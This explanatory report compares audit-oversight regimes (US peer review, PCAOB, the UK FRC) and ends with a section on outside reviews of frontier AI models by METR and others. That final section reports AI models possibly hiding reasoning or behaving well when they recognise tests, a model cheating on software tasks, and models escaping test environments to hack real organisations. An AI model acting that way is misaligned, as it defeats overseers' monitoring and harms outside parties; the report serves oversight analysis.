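The 83 percent pass rate is for firms and the 30 percent failure rate is for individual plan audits, so the two figures together don't show that peer reviewers are soft. Suppose a firm does 60 audits a year, two of them for pension plans, and botches one of the two. A peer reviewer reads six files, including the botched one, and finds the other five sound. The reviewer tells the firm's partners about the bad file but, seeing no wider problem, passes the firm. The Labor Department draws the same file and records a major deficiency, and both judgments are right. The AICPA makes essentially this argument, that one engagement in a minor line of business may not justify marking down a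 whole firm.

A peer review report remains in effect for three years, so the reviewer and the Labor Department may have read different plan audits. The peer review pass rate also includes firms that audit no benefit plans.

The argument is much weaker for a plan's trustees, who want to know whether the firm can audit their plan. The Labor Department obtained each firm's peer review report, which allows a more direct test. Of the 105 deficient audits in the 2023 study, 96 came from firms that had passed, but those firms did 295 of the 307 audits in the sample, so they were bound to account for most of the deficient ones. It is fairer to compare the rate of deficient audits for each grade, which was 96 of 295 (33 percent) for firms that had passed and 7 of 10 for firms that had passed with deficiencies.

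A firm's peer review grade gives some information about the quality of its audits, but much of that information is probably just firm size. Among firms that audited five plans or fewer, 21 of 34 audits were deficient at firms that had passed, compared with 4 of 6 at firms that had passed with deficiencies, which is no real difference. A trustee would learn more by asking how many plans a firm audits than by looking at its grade.

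The 2015 study came to a similar result, with 194 of 234 deficient audits done by firms with clean reports. (It understated the problem for the smallest practices. It gave 52 percent, having divided 49 deficient audits by all 95 in the group, when only 72 of them were deficient. The later study corrects this to 68 percent.)

The nonconforming rates are a better comparison, since they also count individual audits. Between 2022 and 2024 peer reviewers read 5,832 benefit plan audits and judged 22 percent of them nonconforming. The Labor Department's figure was 30 percent. The true gap is wider, because reviewers must read at least one plan audit at every firm that does any, so small practices make up much more of their sample. If the Labor Department had counted one audit per firm instead of weighting by the number of audits, its figure would have been about 56 percent. The comparable Labor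 Department figure is therefore between 30 and 56 percent, probably in the upper half of that range.

Some of this gap could be real improvement, because a new auditing standard for benefit plans took effect just after the period that the Labor Department studied. The re-checks explain another part. If reviewers catch only 64 percent of bad engagements, adjusting their 22 percent for the ones they miss would raise it to about 34 percent. The remaining gap suggests that peer reviewers and government accountants also differ on what counts as a bad audit, and nobody has settled which of them is right. The Labor Department discussed its grading with the AICPA's peer review staff beforehand and graded against the AICPA's own guide to benefit plan audits, so it is hard to accuse it of inventing a stricter test.

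### Brokerage audits

Auditors of brokerages must register with the PCAOB, which has inspected some of their work for years under an "interim" programme, separate from its inspections of issuers' auditors. In 2025 it found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits it selected, down from more than 75 percent in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). It selected 103 audits at 61 firms, and the most frequent problems concerned revenue, journal entries (the individual bookkeeping records, where managers can hide a fraud) and the evaluation of audit results (King & Spalding).

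The trend is hard to read. Accounting Today's *Broker-dealer audits continue to have high deficiency rates* (2024) gives a deficiency rate of 70 percent for 2023, also from 103 audits, and a move from 70 to 66 percent is too small to show a real change in samples of that size. Accounting Today reports that the improvement in 2025 was mostly at the largest firms, but Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Annual Report on Interim Inspections of Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026) reports improvement at firms of various sizes.

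Peer reviewers examine many of the same firms as PCAOB inspectors. A national committee at the AICPA handles the reviews of firms that have to register with the PCAOB. In New York, 28 of the 29 system reviews it ran in 2024 ended in a pass, as did 17 of 26 in 2025, for a combined pass rate of 82 percent. By comparison, the PCAOB finds fault with two-thirds of the brokerage audits it inspects.

Again, the two numbers are compatible. Brokerage work may be a sideline for these firms, the New York group is tiny, and the PCAOB probably picks some audits because they look risky, as it does at the large firms. A tougher examiner is not the whole explanation, because inspectors found faults in only 23 percent of the issuer audits they read in 2025. Brokerage auditors seem to do worse work than issuers' auditors. It is suggestive, though, that the Labor Department and the PCAOB, which the firms neither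 choose nor pay, both found bad work in specialised areas where firms had mostly passed their peer reviews.

The PCAOB's chairman wants a permanent programme for brokerage auditors by early 2027, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Fast-Tracks Inspection Plan for Broker-Dealers* (2026).

### Do peer reviews tell anyone anything?

Academic research on peer review is more favorable than the Labor Department's assessment. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, studied the peer reviews that firms with issuer clients underwent before the PCAOB took over. They found that firms gained clients after a clean opinion and lost them after a modified or adverse one. By contrast, Lennox and Pittman later found that the early PCAOB reports had no noticeable effect on a firm's business. But clients can react to a published opinion whether or not it is accurate, so the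 2005 finding is evidence that people believed the reviewers, but not necessarily that the reviewers were right.

Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009), in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, tested peer review against a more objective outcome, malpractice claims. Using records from a company that insures audit firms, they found that the weaknesses peer reviewers reported were associated with later claims. This is the best evidence in favour of peer review, because an injured client's decision to sue doesn't depend on the auditor's grade. However, claims are rare and depend on who can afford to sue, and reviewers may simply be noticing that a firm takes on risky clients.

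*Comparing Self-Regulation and Statutory Regulation* (Anantharaman, 2012) compared peer reviews and PCAOB inspections of the same audit firms and found the PCAOB more critical. Peer reviewers' friendliness toward the firms they review would produce that result, but so would the difference in method, since PCAOB reports list faults in particular audits and peer reviewers give an opinion on a firm's quality control system.

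In *How Should the Auditors Be Audited?*, a comment on Lennox and Pittman's study, DeFond (2010) weighed the inspectors' independence against the peer reviewers' working knowledge. Which matters more is an empirical question, and the re-checks provide some evidence for today's programme. The AICPA sent in specialists, who were also practising accountants, and they found many bad files that the original reviewers had missed. Specialised knowledge explains part of that, but the specialists were also working for the AICPA and not for the firm under review.

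Reidenbach (2020) found that, for benefit plans, a firm's reputation and status in the industry were strongly associated with its peer review outcomes. The study also found some evidence that a review by a prominent firm brings in clients. These results fit the Labor Department's finding that firms that audit plans only occasionally do weaker audits.

These studies and the Labor Department's figures can both be right. Peer review grades can identify a few poor firms, which is enough for a researcher with hundreds of reports to find a correlation. Many other firms that audit pension plans badly can still receive grades that reassure their clients.

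### The AICPA's reply and its reforms

When the 2015 study came out, the AICPA said it took the findings seriously, the Journal of Accountancy reported. It had started the specialist re-checks the year before. Since then it has required more training from people who review must-select work. It gives written feedback to reviewers who miss a bad engagement and sends a formal letter to those who do so repeatedly. It also measures the organisations that run the programme against benchmarks. In 2024 its observers sat in on 53 acceptance meetings and examined 199 of the reviews under discussion, and their comments delayed acceptance of 19 of them.

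After the 2015 study, the Labor Department sent the AICPA its list of 7,330 firms that audited benefit plans. About 1,000 of them turned out not to be properly enrolled in any peer review programme, though a second check reduced that number to 300.

The AICPA's Employee Benefit Plan Audit Quality Center is a voluntary body whose members commit to specific training and name a partner responsible for plan audits. In the 2023 study, 30 percent of members' audits were deficient, compared with 71 percent of non-members' audits. Firm size accounts for some of this gap, since every firm in the sample with 100 or more plan audits was a member. But among firms that audited fewer than 25 plans, 32 of 68 members' audits were deficient, compared with 21 of 28 non-members' audits. Membership may not have caused the difference, because careful firms may be more likely to join. The center has since pointed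 members to tools for the areas where the study found the most faults (AICPA (2024)).

The U.S. Department of Labor credits the re-checks with improving reviewers' knowledge, but in its 2023 study it still called peer review "ineffective in identifying deficient plan audit work". The Department wanted the public to be told when a reviewer finds a bad plan audit, and it wanted every firm that audits plans to have an engagement review of that work as well as a system review. The first change seems especially cheap to implement. At present the reviewer tells the firm, which has no reason to tell its next client.

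The AICPA's public file shows outsiders every enrolled firm's status and the date of its last review, but it shows the firm's grade only if the firm has opted in or belongs to certain AICPA groups, one of which is the benefit plan center (AICPA's *PR Oversight and Transparency* (2025)). Since members of that center do about 90 percent of plan audits, most trustees could look up their auditor's grade. But most of the worst plan auditors are among the firms whose grades are hardest to find.

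New York's oversight committee also complains in its draft report that the programme's data are late and sometimes wrong, and that the AICPA could not give it a complete list of firms. The committee's members did think that dedicated professionals ran the acceptance panels. The committee monitored 132 firms with poor grades in 2025 and made 31 referrals for professional discipline. Confidentiality rules limit what state oversight bodies may see, and the AICPA's own overseers faulted one administering body for letting a state board's employee look at confidential review papers.

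The Labor Department can reject a plan's annual filing over a bad audit and fine the people who run the plan, but it cannot punish the auditor. Between the two studies, the department made 258 referrals to state licensing boards and 178 to the AICPA's ethics division. For more than 30 years, its inspector general has asked Congress to let the department register, suspend and fine plan auditors, but Congress had not done so when the 2023 study appeared.

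## Audit quality grades in the United Kingdom

American inspectors list the faults they find in an audit. The United Kingdom's regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), also gives each audit it inspects one of four grades.

The Financial Reporting Council's (FRC's) Audit Quality Review team inspects the audits of public interest entities, which include UK-listed companies, banks and some insurers. It also covers large companies on AIM (London's junior stock market), syndicates at the Lloyd's insurance market and the biggest local public bodies. According to the FRC's *Audit Quality Review (overview)*, professional bodies inspect other legally required audits, though the FRC can take back an inspection. The largest of these bodies is the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). This resembles the American split between the PCAOB and peer review, except that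 in the UK one regulator oversees both parts.

### How the team picks and reads an audit

The FRC inspects the twelve largest firms every year and smaller ones every three or six years. In its 2025/26 cycle it completed 116 inspections, 103 of them at the six largest firms (the Big Four, BDO and Forvis Mazars). Nearly all the accounts had year-ends between June 2024 and May 2025. The FRC published the results in July 2026 in its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*.

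The FRC's inspection team chooses audits by the company's importance to the market, the risk that something is wrong, and the FRC's priority sectors. In 2025/26 it added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality between these and the riskier audits. This is surprising, since at EY in the United States the audits picked by risk were deficient more than three times as often as those picked at random. But the FRC did not publish the figures behind its comparison, and a moderate difference could easily go undetected in two such small groups.

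Inspectors always look at how the auditors assessed risk, planned the work and reported to the audit committee. They then review the work on a few important areas, most often revenue and impairment (whether an asset is still worth the amount in the accounts). They assess whether the evidence was sufficient and the main judgements were reasonable, but do not check compliance with every rule. They also record good work, such as a KPMG audit in which forensic specialists helped to assess the risk of fraud, making the team's tests of bookkeeping entries more effective.

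### From findings to a grade

Inspectors divide the faults they report into "key findings", which concern the evidence, an important judgement or something equally serious, and "other findings", which call for specific action on future audits.

| Grade | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Good | Nothing worth reporting |
| Limited improvements required | Other findings only |
| Improvements required | At least one key finding |
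| Significant improvements required | Key findings serious enough to cast likely doubt on the audit opinion |

A single key finding puts an audit in the third or fourth grade, while an audit with only lesser findings stays in the second, however many it has. The FRC's headline figure combines the top two grades, so an audit with eight lesser findings counts the same as an audit with none.

As in the United States, a bad grade does not necessarily mean the accounts are wrong, though sometimes they are. At one BDO audit in 2025/26, the team did too little work on the value of a parent company's investments and missed a material misstatement.

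A grade shows how bad an audit was, which a PCAOB deficiency does not. In 2025/26 the FRC gave 21 audits "improvements required" and three "significant improvements required". The PCAOB would put an audit with one serious gap and an audit with almost no evidence in the same Part I.A, and readers would have to tell them apart from the descriptions. But those descriptions are fuller than anything the FRC publishes about a single audit, and they cite the standards the auditor failed to meet. Grading also needs more judgement than the PCAOB's approach. Inspectors weigh the findings separately and together, and a firm's published result depends on where they draw the line between a key finding and a lesser one.

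### Five years of results

The table shows how many of each firm's inspected audits received one of the top two grades. The figures for "all other firms" combine the results of the smaller firms that audit public interest entities.

| Firm | 2021/22 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 14 of 17 (82%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 16 of 17 (94%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
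| EY | 11 of 17 (65%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 13 of 17 (76%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| KPMG | 16 of 19 (84%) | 14 of 19 (74%) | 17 of 19 (89%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| PwC | 15 of 18 (83%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 13 of 17 (76%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 17 of 19 (89%) |
| BDO | 7 of 12 (58%) | 9 of 13 (69%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Forvis Mazars | 4 of 8 (50%) | 5 of 9 (56%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
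| All other firms | 22% | 38% | 21% | 38% | 46% |

The Big Four's combined result rose from 56 of 71 audits (79 percent) to 72 of 79 (91 percent), a bigger increase than chance would usually produce. The order of the firms in any one year means very little, because one audit changes a firm's percentage by about five points. PwC's 2025/26 result excludes its audit of the retailer WH Smith because the FRC opened an investigation before the inspection was finished. An investigation does not establish that the work was bad, but a low grade would have reduced PwC's figure from 89 to 85 percent.

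BDO had good results in 35 of 66 inspections over five years, a record too long to attribute to chance. In the latest cycle, inspectors reviewed 11 BDO audits that the firm had chosen for extra help, and four still fell short.

The FRC reports 83 percent for the six largest firms and 46 percent for the rest, but the more important divide is between the Big Four and all other firms. BDO and Forvis Mazars, which the FRC counts among the six largest, together managed 14 of 24 (58 percent), not far above the smaller firms' six of 13.

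Audit quality also varies among the smaller firms. The FRC describes sustained high quality at Grant Thornton and RSM, while Crowe, MHA and PKF Littlejohn remain below the required standard. The six firms ranked just below the largest had only 24 inspections between them in three years, and half of the inspected audits received one of the two lower grades.

ICAEW's *FRC publishes annual audit firm inspection results* (2025) reported the regulator's concern that the gap between the largest firms and the others might be growing. The rise from 38 to 46 percent since then is too small, on so few audits, to show that the gap is closing. But the worst grade, "significant improvements required", has become less common among the smaller firms. *Tier two and tier three audit firms*, a summary by ICAS, the Scottish accountants' institute, lists five such grades in 2022/23, or 38 percent of those firms'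 inspected audits. In 2025/26 there were two in 13.

Firms outside the largest six carry out 22 percent of public interest audits but earn only 5 percent of the fees, so their weaker audits mostly affect people who invest in small listed companies. These firms have typically had less contact with the FRC, which may help explain the weakness, since evidence from abroad suggests that inspection improves audits. But they also have less money to spend on specialists and training.

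In 2025/26, professional bodies rated 92 percent of the audits they inspected at smaller firms good or generally acceptable, compared with 46 percent for the FRC. The FRC suggests that its inspections cover larger and more complex audits, which probably explains part of the gap.

At KPMG, by contrast, the FRC was satisfied with 19 of the 20 audits it inspected, but ICAEW was satisfied with only five of eight, down from ten of ten the year before. KPMG said that its central quality staff did not routinely support the audits that ICAEW inspects. Giving the most support to audits of listed companies is sensible, but it means that a regulator's results may be a poor guide to the firm's other audits.

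### Why countries' rates do not match

The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its members each year about their inspections of the big global audit networks. The survey showed a slight rise in problems in 2025, but it combines results from regulators that choose audits in different ways and disagree about how serious a fault must be before it counts.

Suppose three regulators inspect the same ten audits. Three audits have no faults, five have only lesser faults, and two have a serious gap in the evidence that does not put the opinion in doubt. The FRC would report that 80 percent were good or needed limited improvements. A regulator that counted every fault would find problems in 70 percent, and a regulator that counted only doubtful opinions would find none.

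The British and American figures for poor audits measure different things. The FRC gave its two lower grades to 9 percent of the Big Four audits it inspected in Britain in 2025/26, and the PCAOB found 8 percent deficient in 2025. One of PwC's two low grades was for failing to deal with a threat to the auditors' independence, which the PCAOB would report in Part I.C, outside its deficiency rate. Weak audit work on a company's internal controls counts as a deficiency in the United States even if the audit of the accounts was sound, while British law does not require auditors to give an opinion on controls. If only the FRC's lowest grade matches a Part I.A deficiency, the British rate for the Big Four is zero.

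Changes within one country are a better guide, if the inspectors' methods stay the same. The British Big Four's rate was again 9 percent in 2024/25, while the rate at their American counterparts, which are separate partnerships, more than halved over about the same period. In an older report, the FRC warned that its focus on faults could make British auditing look worse than auditing elsewhere, and said that foreign regulators raised the same issues.

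### Who learns the grade of a single audit

The FRC sends a confidential report on each audit it inspects, including the grade and findings, to the audit firm and the chair of the company's audit committee. This is better than the American practice, under which the client's board may have to ask for the results, because the chair can do something about a bad auditor.

Shareholders don't get the report. The FRC lists the companies whose audits it has inspected, but confidentiality law allows it to describe the findings only anonymously. A reader can therefore learn that the FRC inspected a particular company's audit and that two of the 20 EY audits it inspected did badly, but not whether that company's audit was one of the two.

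After Carillion collapsed in 2018, the government asked Sir John Kingman, a former Treasury official, to review the FRC. He recommended publishing the reports on individual audits, including the grades. There is a good case for this because shareholders vote on whether to reappoint the auditor, and they need to know how good its work was to vote sensibly. A firm's average is little help, since even a firm with a 90 percent record may have done their company's audit badly. Partners would also have more reason to do the work properly if they expected the grade to be published.

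The main objection to publishing the grades is that readers would misunderstand them. A newspaper might report that a company had "failed" its audit when the accounts were right and the auditor was at fault, and the company's lenders might react before anyone explained. In 2025/26, publication would have linked 24 companies to a low grade, only three of them to the lowest. Other companies with equally poor audits would not have been named because nobody inspected those audits. Auditors would also fight harder over each grade, as American firms now do by taking inspection findings to the SEC.

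These objections are serious, but they apply mainly to publishing a grade immediately and without explanation. The FRC could publish the grade after the next year's audit was complete and explain what the auditor had left out. The company's shareholders would still learn something useful about the firm they were about to reappoint.

The argument over public reporting continued when the FRC consulted on its supervision in 2025. According to the FRC's *An evolved audit supervision approach* (2026), firms worried about their reputations and misleading press coverage, while the people who rely on audits wanted clearer indicators of quality and more comparisons between firms. The professional bodies wanted more emphasis on learning than on grades.

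### Fewer graded inspections

In April 2026 the FRC began to reduce graded inspections at firms that consistently do good work and to rely more on their systems for managing quality. It plans 66 graded inspections at the Big Four in 2026/27, down from the 80 it selected for 2025/26. KPMG's number falls from 20 to 15. BDO will get more inspections than normal because of its poor record. The FRC has also dropped its aim of inspecting the audits of the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London market, over five years.

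The Financial Reporting Council is adding ungraded inspections that follow up earlier faults or examine one topic across several audits. These may do more to correct bad work than grading, since inspectors can focus on a specific problem. But they will not count towards the published percentages, which will be based on fewer audits and be harder to compare with earlier years. With 15 graded inspections, one bad audit will change KPMG's result by nearly seven percentage points.

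The FRC still uses the same four grades, but it has changed how it reports them. From 2012 to 2025 it published a separate report on each major firm, according to its *Audit Supervision Reports*. It now publishes one yearly review, with a shorter appendix for each of the six largest firms and a combined one for the next six. The combined appendix describes each firm in words but gives results only for the group as a whole. The FRC will consider individual appendices for all twelve firms in 2027.

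Large British audit firms publish their yearly conclusions about their quality systems, while American firms will report theirs to the PCAOB in confidence under QC 1000. MHA said it could not conclude with reasonable assurance that its system was working in March 2025. EY's British firm disclosed severe deficiencies in how it enforced limits on auditors' time with a client and in how it handled a whistleblower's report. The FRC complained that EY had not explained these deficiencies in enough detail.

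It is hard to know how far to trust firms' reviews of their own audits. BDO's internal reviewers rated 89 percent of the audits they read in 2025 as good or needing only limited improvements, while the FRC gave those grades to 50 percent. KPMG's internal reviewers were stricter than the FRC and found only 66 percent of audits fully compliant. The firms and the FRC looked at different audits and used different scales, so neither gap proves that a firm's reviewers were wrong. But reducing inspections of BDO because its own figures had improved would be risky. The FRC plans to test the firms' reviewers with "corroboratory" inspections, which sound similar to the AICPA's re-checks of peer reviewers. If it publishes how often its inspectors and the firms' reviewers disagree, readers can judge whether relying on the firms is justified.

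Smaller firms worry that lighter inspection of the large firms will shift the burden onto them. The FRC says it will reduce the scope of inspections at the smaller firms too, and give them more practical support. As a group, these firms have the highest share of bad audits.

### The plan to replace the FRC

Kingman also recommended a new regulator with statutory powers. Successive governments adopted the idea under the name Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority. In November 2023 the Conservatives shelved the bill to create it. Labour revived the bill in July 2024 but dropped it in January 2026 (City AM, *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to 'avoid' costs on firms*). The bill would also have treated some large private companies as public interest entities, subjecting their audits to closer scrutiny (Grogan-Fenn (2026), in *Regulation Regression*).

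The minister cited the cost to business, the improvement in auditing since Carillion and the shortage of parliamentary time. The grades support the claim of improvement at the Big Four, but hardly at BDO, and the smaller firms are still well behind. A week earlier, the FRC's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, had urged the government to legislate in "peacetime" instead of waiting for another scandal. The chief executive of ICAEW, whose members include many of the auditors concerned, said he was disappointed. Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform* reported his warning that the gains since 2018 were fragile, along with similar criticism from investors.

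The government still intends to put the FRC on "a proper statutory footing" when Parliament has time, according to Gallagher's *Audit Reform* (2026). Moriarty welcomed the promise because the FRC has gaps in its power to demand information. For now, the FRC remains a company that carries out public duties under a mix of laws and voluntary agreements. Then, on 30 November 2026, the government abandoned a plan to regulate actuaries by statute and left the FRC to oversee them by agreement, according to Professional Pensions' *Government confirms it will not move forward with actuarial regulation reform* (2026).

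## How outside reviewers of frontier AI models have worked so far

The few organisations that audit AI models from outside have no regulator like the FRC to grade their work. One of them, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), has described its reviews of the AI developer Anthropic in some detail. METR accepts no payment for this work, which avoids the arrangement that seems to have biased the pollution auditors in Gujarat. But Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and credit for running them, and a developer that disliked a review could refuse to co-operate with the next one.

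### What Anthropic gave METR in 2025

In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. It assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that a model would act on its own, in ways its developer did not intend, and contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. The report was a practice run, because Claude Opus 4, the main model it covered, had not crossed the threshold at which Anthropic would rely on such a report under its safety policy (Anthropic, 2025).

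Anthropic considered nine ways a model could do serious damage, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. Its three general arguments against all nine were that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complicated tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

METR started its review on 20 August. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team received the unredacted report, sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and a draft review by an internal Anthropic team. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4.

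METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned the model's reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to keep the intentions but stop writing them down, so a trace without them is much weaker evidence that the model has none. Anthropic first answered that its training had included a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

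### What METR could not check

Anthropic's correction shows that a reviewer's questions can improve the record when the developer is honest, but they offer less protection against a dishonest one. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR completed only one interview before it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview is weak reassurance.

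METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, went into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It had only Anthropic's word for much of what it knew about the training. The PCAOB faulted EY for relying on inquiry alone in its audit of Issuer C.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic had tested Opus 4 itself, and METR mostly read the write-up and asked questions rather than trying to audit the model from scratch. METR considered using its own examples to test Anthropic's monitors, the systems meant to detect misbehaviour. It dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the examples did not match the behaviour the monitors were meant to detect. In this review, METR acted more like a PCAOB inspector reading an audit file than the auditor who prepared it.

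### Where METR disagreed

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low. But it raised three issues it called significant, meaning they created real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the conclusion.

1. Opus 4 might not need to write out its reasoning in order to pursue a bad goal, so a clean trace could mislead.
2. It might recognise tests of its behaviour as tests and behave well for that reason.
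3. Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. Both might be within reach of existing models if the company took no precautions.

METR was also unimpressed by experiments in which auditors had found flaws that researchers planted in a model. It thought those flaws were so broad and easy to trigger that finding them was little evidence that auditors could find subtler ones.

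METR's review of Anthropic's report listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier draft, largely because Anthropic changed the report in response. METR published its list of assumptions but not Anthropic's answers. Anthropic read the review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and made no changes to it. METR also examined Anthropic's redactions to the report and found them reasonable, which gives readers some assurance about passages they cannot see.

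### The 2026 reviews

METR reviewed two more Anthropic assessments in the first half of 2026, both concerning a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Review published | Subject | METR on Anthropic's conclusion | METR on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | Rigorous enough overall |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Several supporting claims weak |
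| May 2026 | Catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research | Agreed | Inadequate |

METR agreed with Anthropic all three times. It is hard to tell from this whether METR is a lenient reviewer, because the risk may really have been low each time. METR's opinion of the evidence is more informative, and that opinion became less favorable as the model improved.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. The review marks as "Uncertain" one of Anthropic's main claims, that its model Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR doubted this because the model might know when it was being tested, and because those tests had already missed some misbehaviour. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's software tasks, against five for the previous model, although it had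 used different equipment and checks for the two models.

Anthropic told METR privately that one of the company's sabotage experiments had a flawed method, and that the model had probably been less successful at covert sabotage than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed mistakes.

METR settled several disagreements based on private correspondence, so readers can see that it withdrew an objection but not always why. Under AS 1215, a financial auditor must put such evidence in the audit file, where an inspector can read it.

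METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) was mainly about a survey. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR explains that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The lowest probability offered on the form was "<50%", so someone who put the chance at 40 percent would have counted as a no.

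METR accepted, based on the summaries it saw, that the five people had not been strongly pressured. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied high risk. Anyone who had misread the question and mistakenly given a reassuring answer was not asked again, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring.

METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the version of the report it first received. It agreed because its own tests of the model supported Anthropic's conclusion, as did months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. An auditor with little documentation may also look for evidence elsewhere. However, evidence from public use is available only after a release, so it cannot help a developer decide whether to release a model.

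METR published two versions of each 2026 review, one reviewing Anthropic's report as it arrived and one that took account of corrections. Readers can therefore see which objections METR dropped and why. They cannot do this with PCAOB inspections, because the PCAOB keeps its drafts confidential. However, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of both reviews. METR said it wanted to limit this right to redactions in future.

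### The lowest level of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how strong a conclusion an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover one system. Level 1 is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and look at the whole company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest.

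METR's reviews fit the description of level 1 well. They covered particular models and would probably not have caught a developer that had prepared consistent false answers. But the 2025 review went beyond reading public documents, which was all that most outside assessments did when the paper appeared in January 2026.

The paper describes a field that had few common rules at the time. Developers who granted deeper access usually did so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public, so outsiders could seldom learn whether an evaluator had chosen its own tests or accepted the developer's, or whether anyone had softened a bad result. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to AEF-1, one of the early attempts at common standards, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Evaluators were thus helping to write the rules for their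 own work, as accountants did for auditors before 2002.

### Irregular's misconfigured tests

METR's reviews might have reached a wrong conclusion. An outside evaluator can also cause harm by running a test badly. Irregular, a startup with offices in Israel and the United States, tests the hacking abilities of AI models for several developers. The developers switch off a model's safeguards for these tests, so the test environment has to keep the model away from real targets.

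In some of Irregular's tests, models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet and compromised outside organisations, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In one scenario, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website's address.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that this led Anthropic to search its own records, and that it found Claude models had hacked three organisations during evaluations. The Hugging Face breach appears to be a separate kind of failure from the ones at Irregular, because Fortune describes it as an escape from a secure environment, while Irregular said its cases involved no escape.

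Meta's case became public through the press. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cited unnamed sources, one of whom said the model had changed the hacked company's internal systems. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the breach on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to a CNN report that Willison (2026) quotes. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that month, noting that Meta had shared preliminary findings and was still investigating.

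Irregular said it had no "current open issues". A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the firm had cut off internet access for every model it tests and would not restore it without a new way to contain them. The explanations of what went wrong come from Irregular, its clients and unnamed people. Semafor mentions no outside examination of Irregular's procedures, and does not report when the Meta test took place, who noticed the breach or how many other tests had the same fault. METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents by early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That inquiry is about the developer, though it might also reveal something about the tester.

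The experts Semafor interviewed disagreed about how serious the lapse was. Matthew Mittelsteadt, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considered keeping models off the internet a basic control. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, suggested that existing best practice might no longer be enough. Both may be right, though the remedies differ. Somebody checking Irregular's quality control could have caught a neglected precaution before a model did any damage, but the firm would have passed a check against outdated precautions.

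### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise that day. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) noted that the evaluators still had no uniform rules and far less power than the companies they assess.

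Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have offices and equipment at the company and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can no longer veto METR's findings, and METR may object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are clearly better than those in the spring, although Reuters had reported days before the announcement that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

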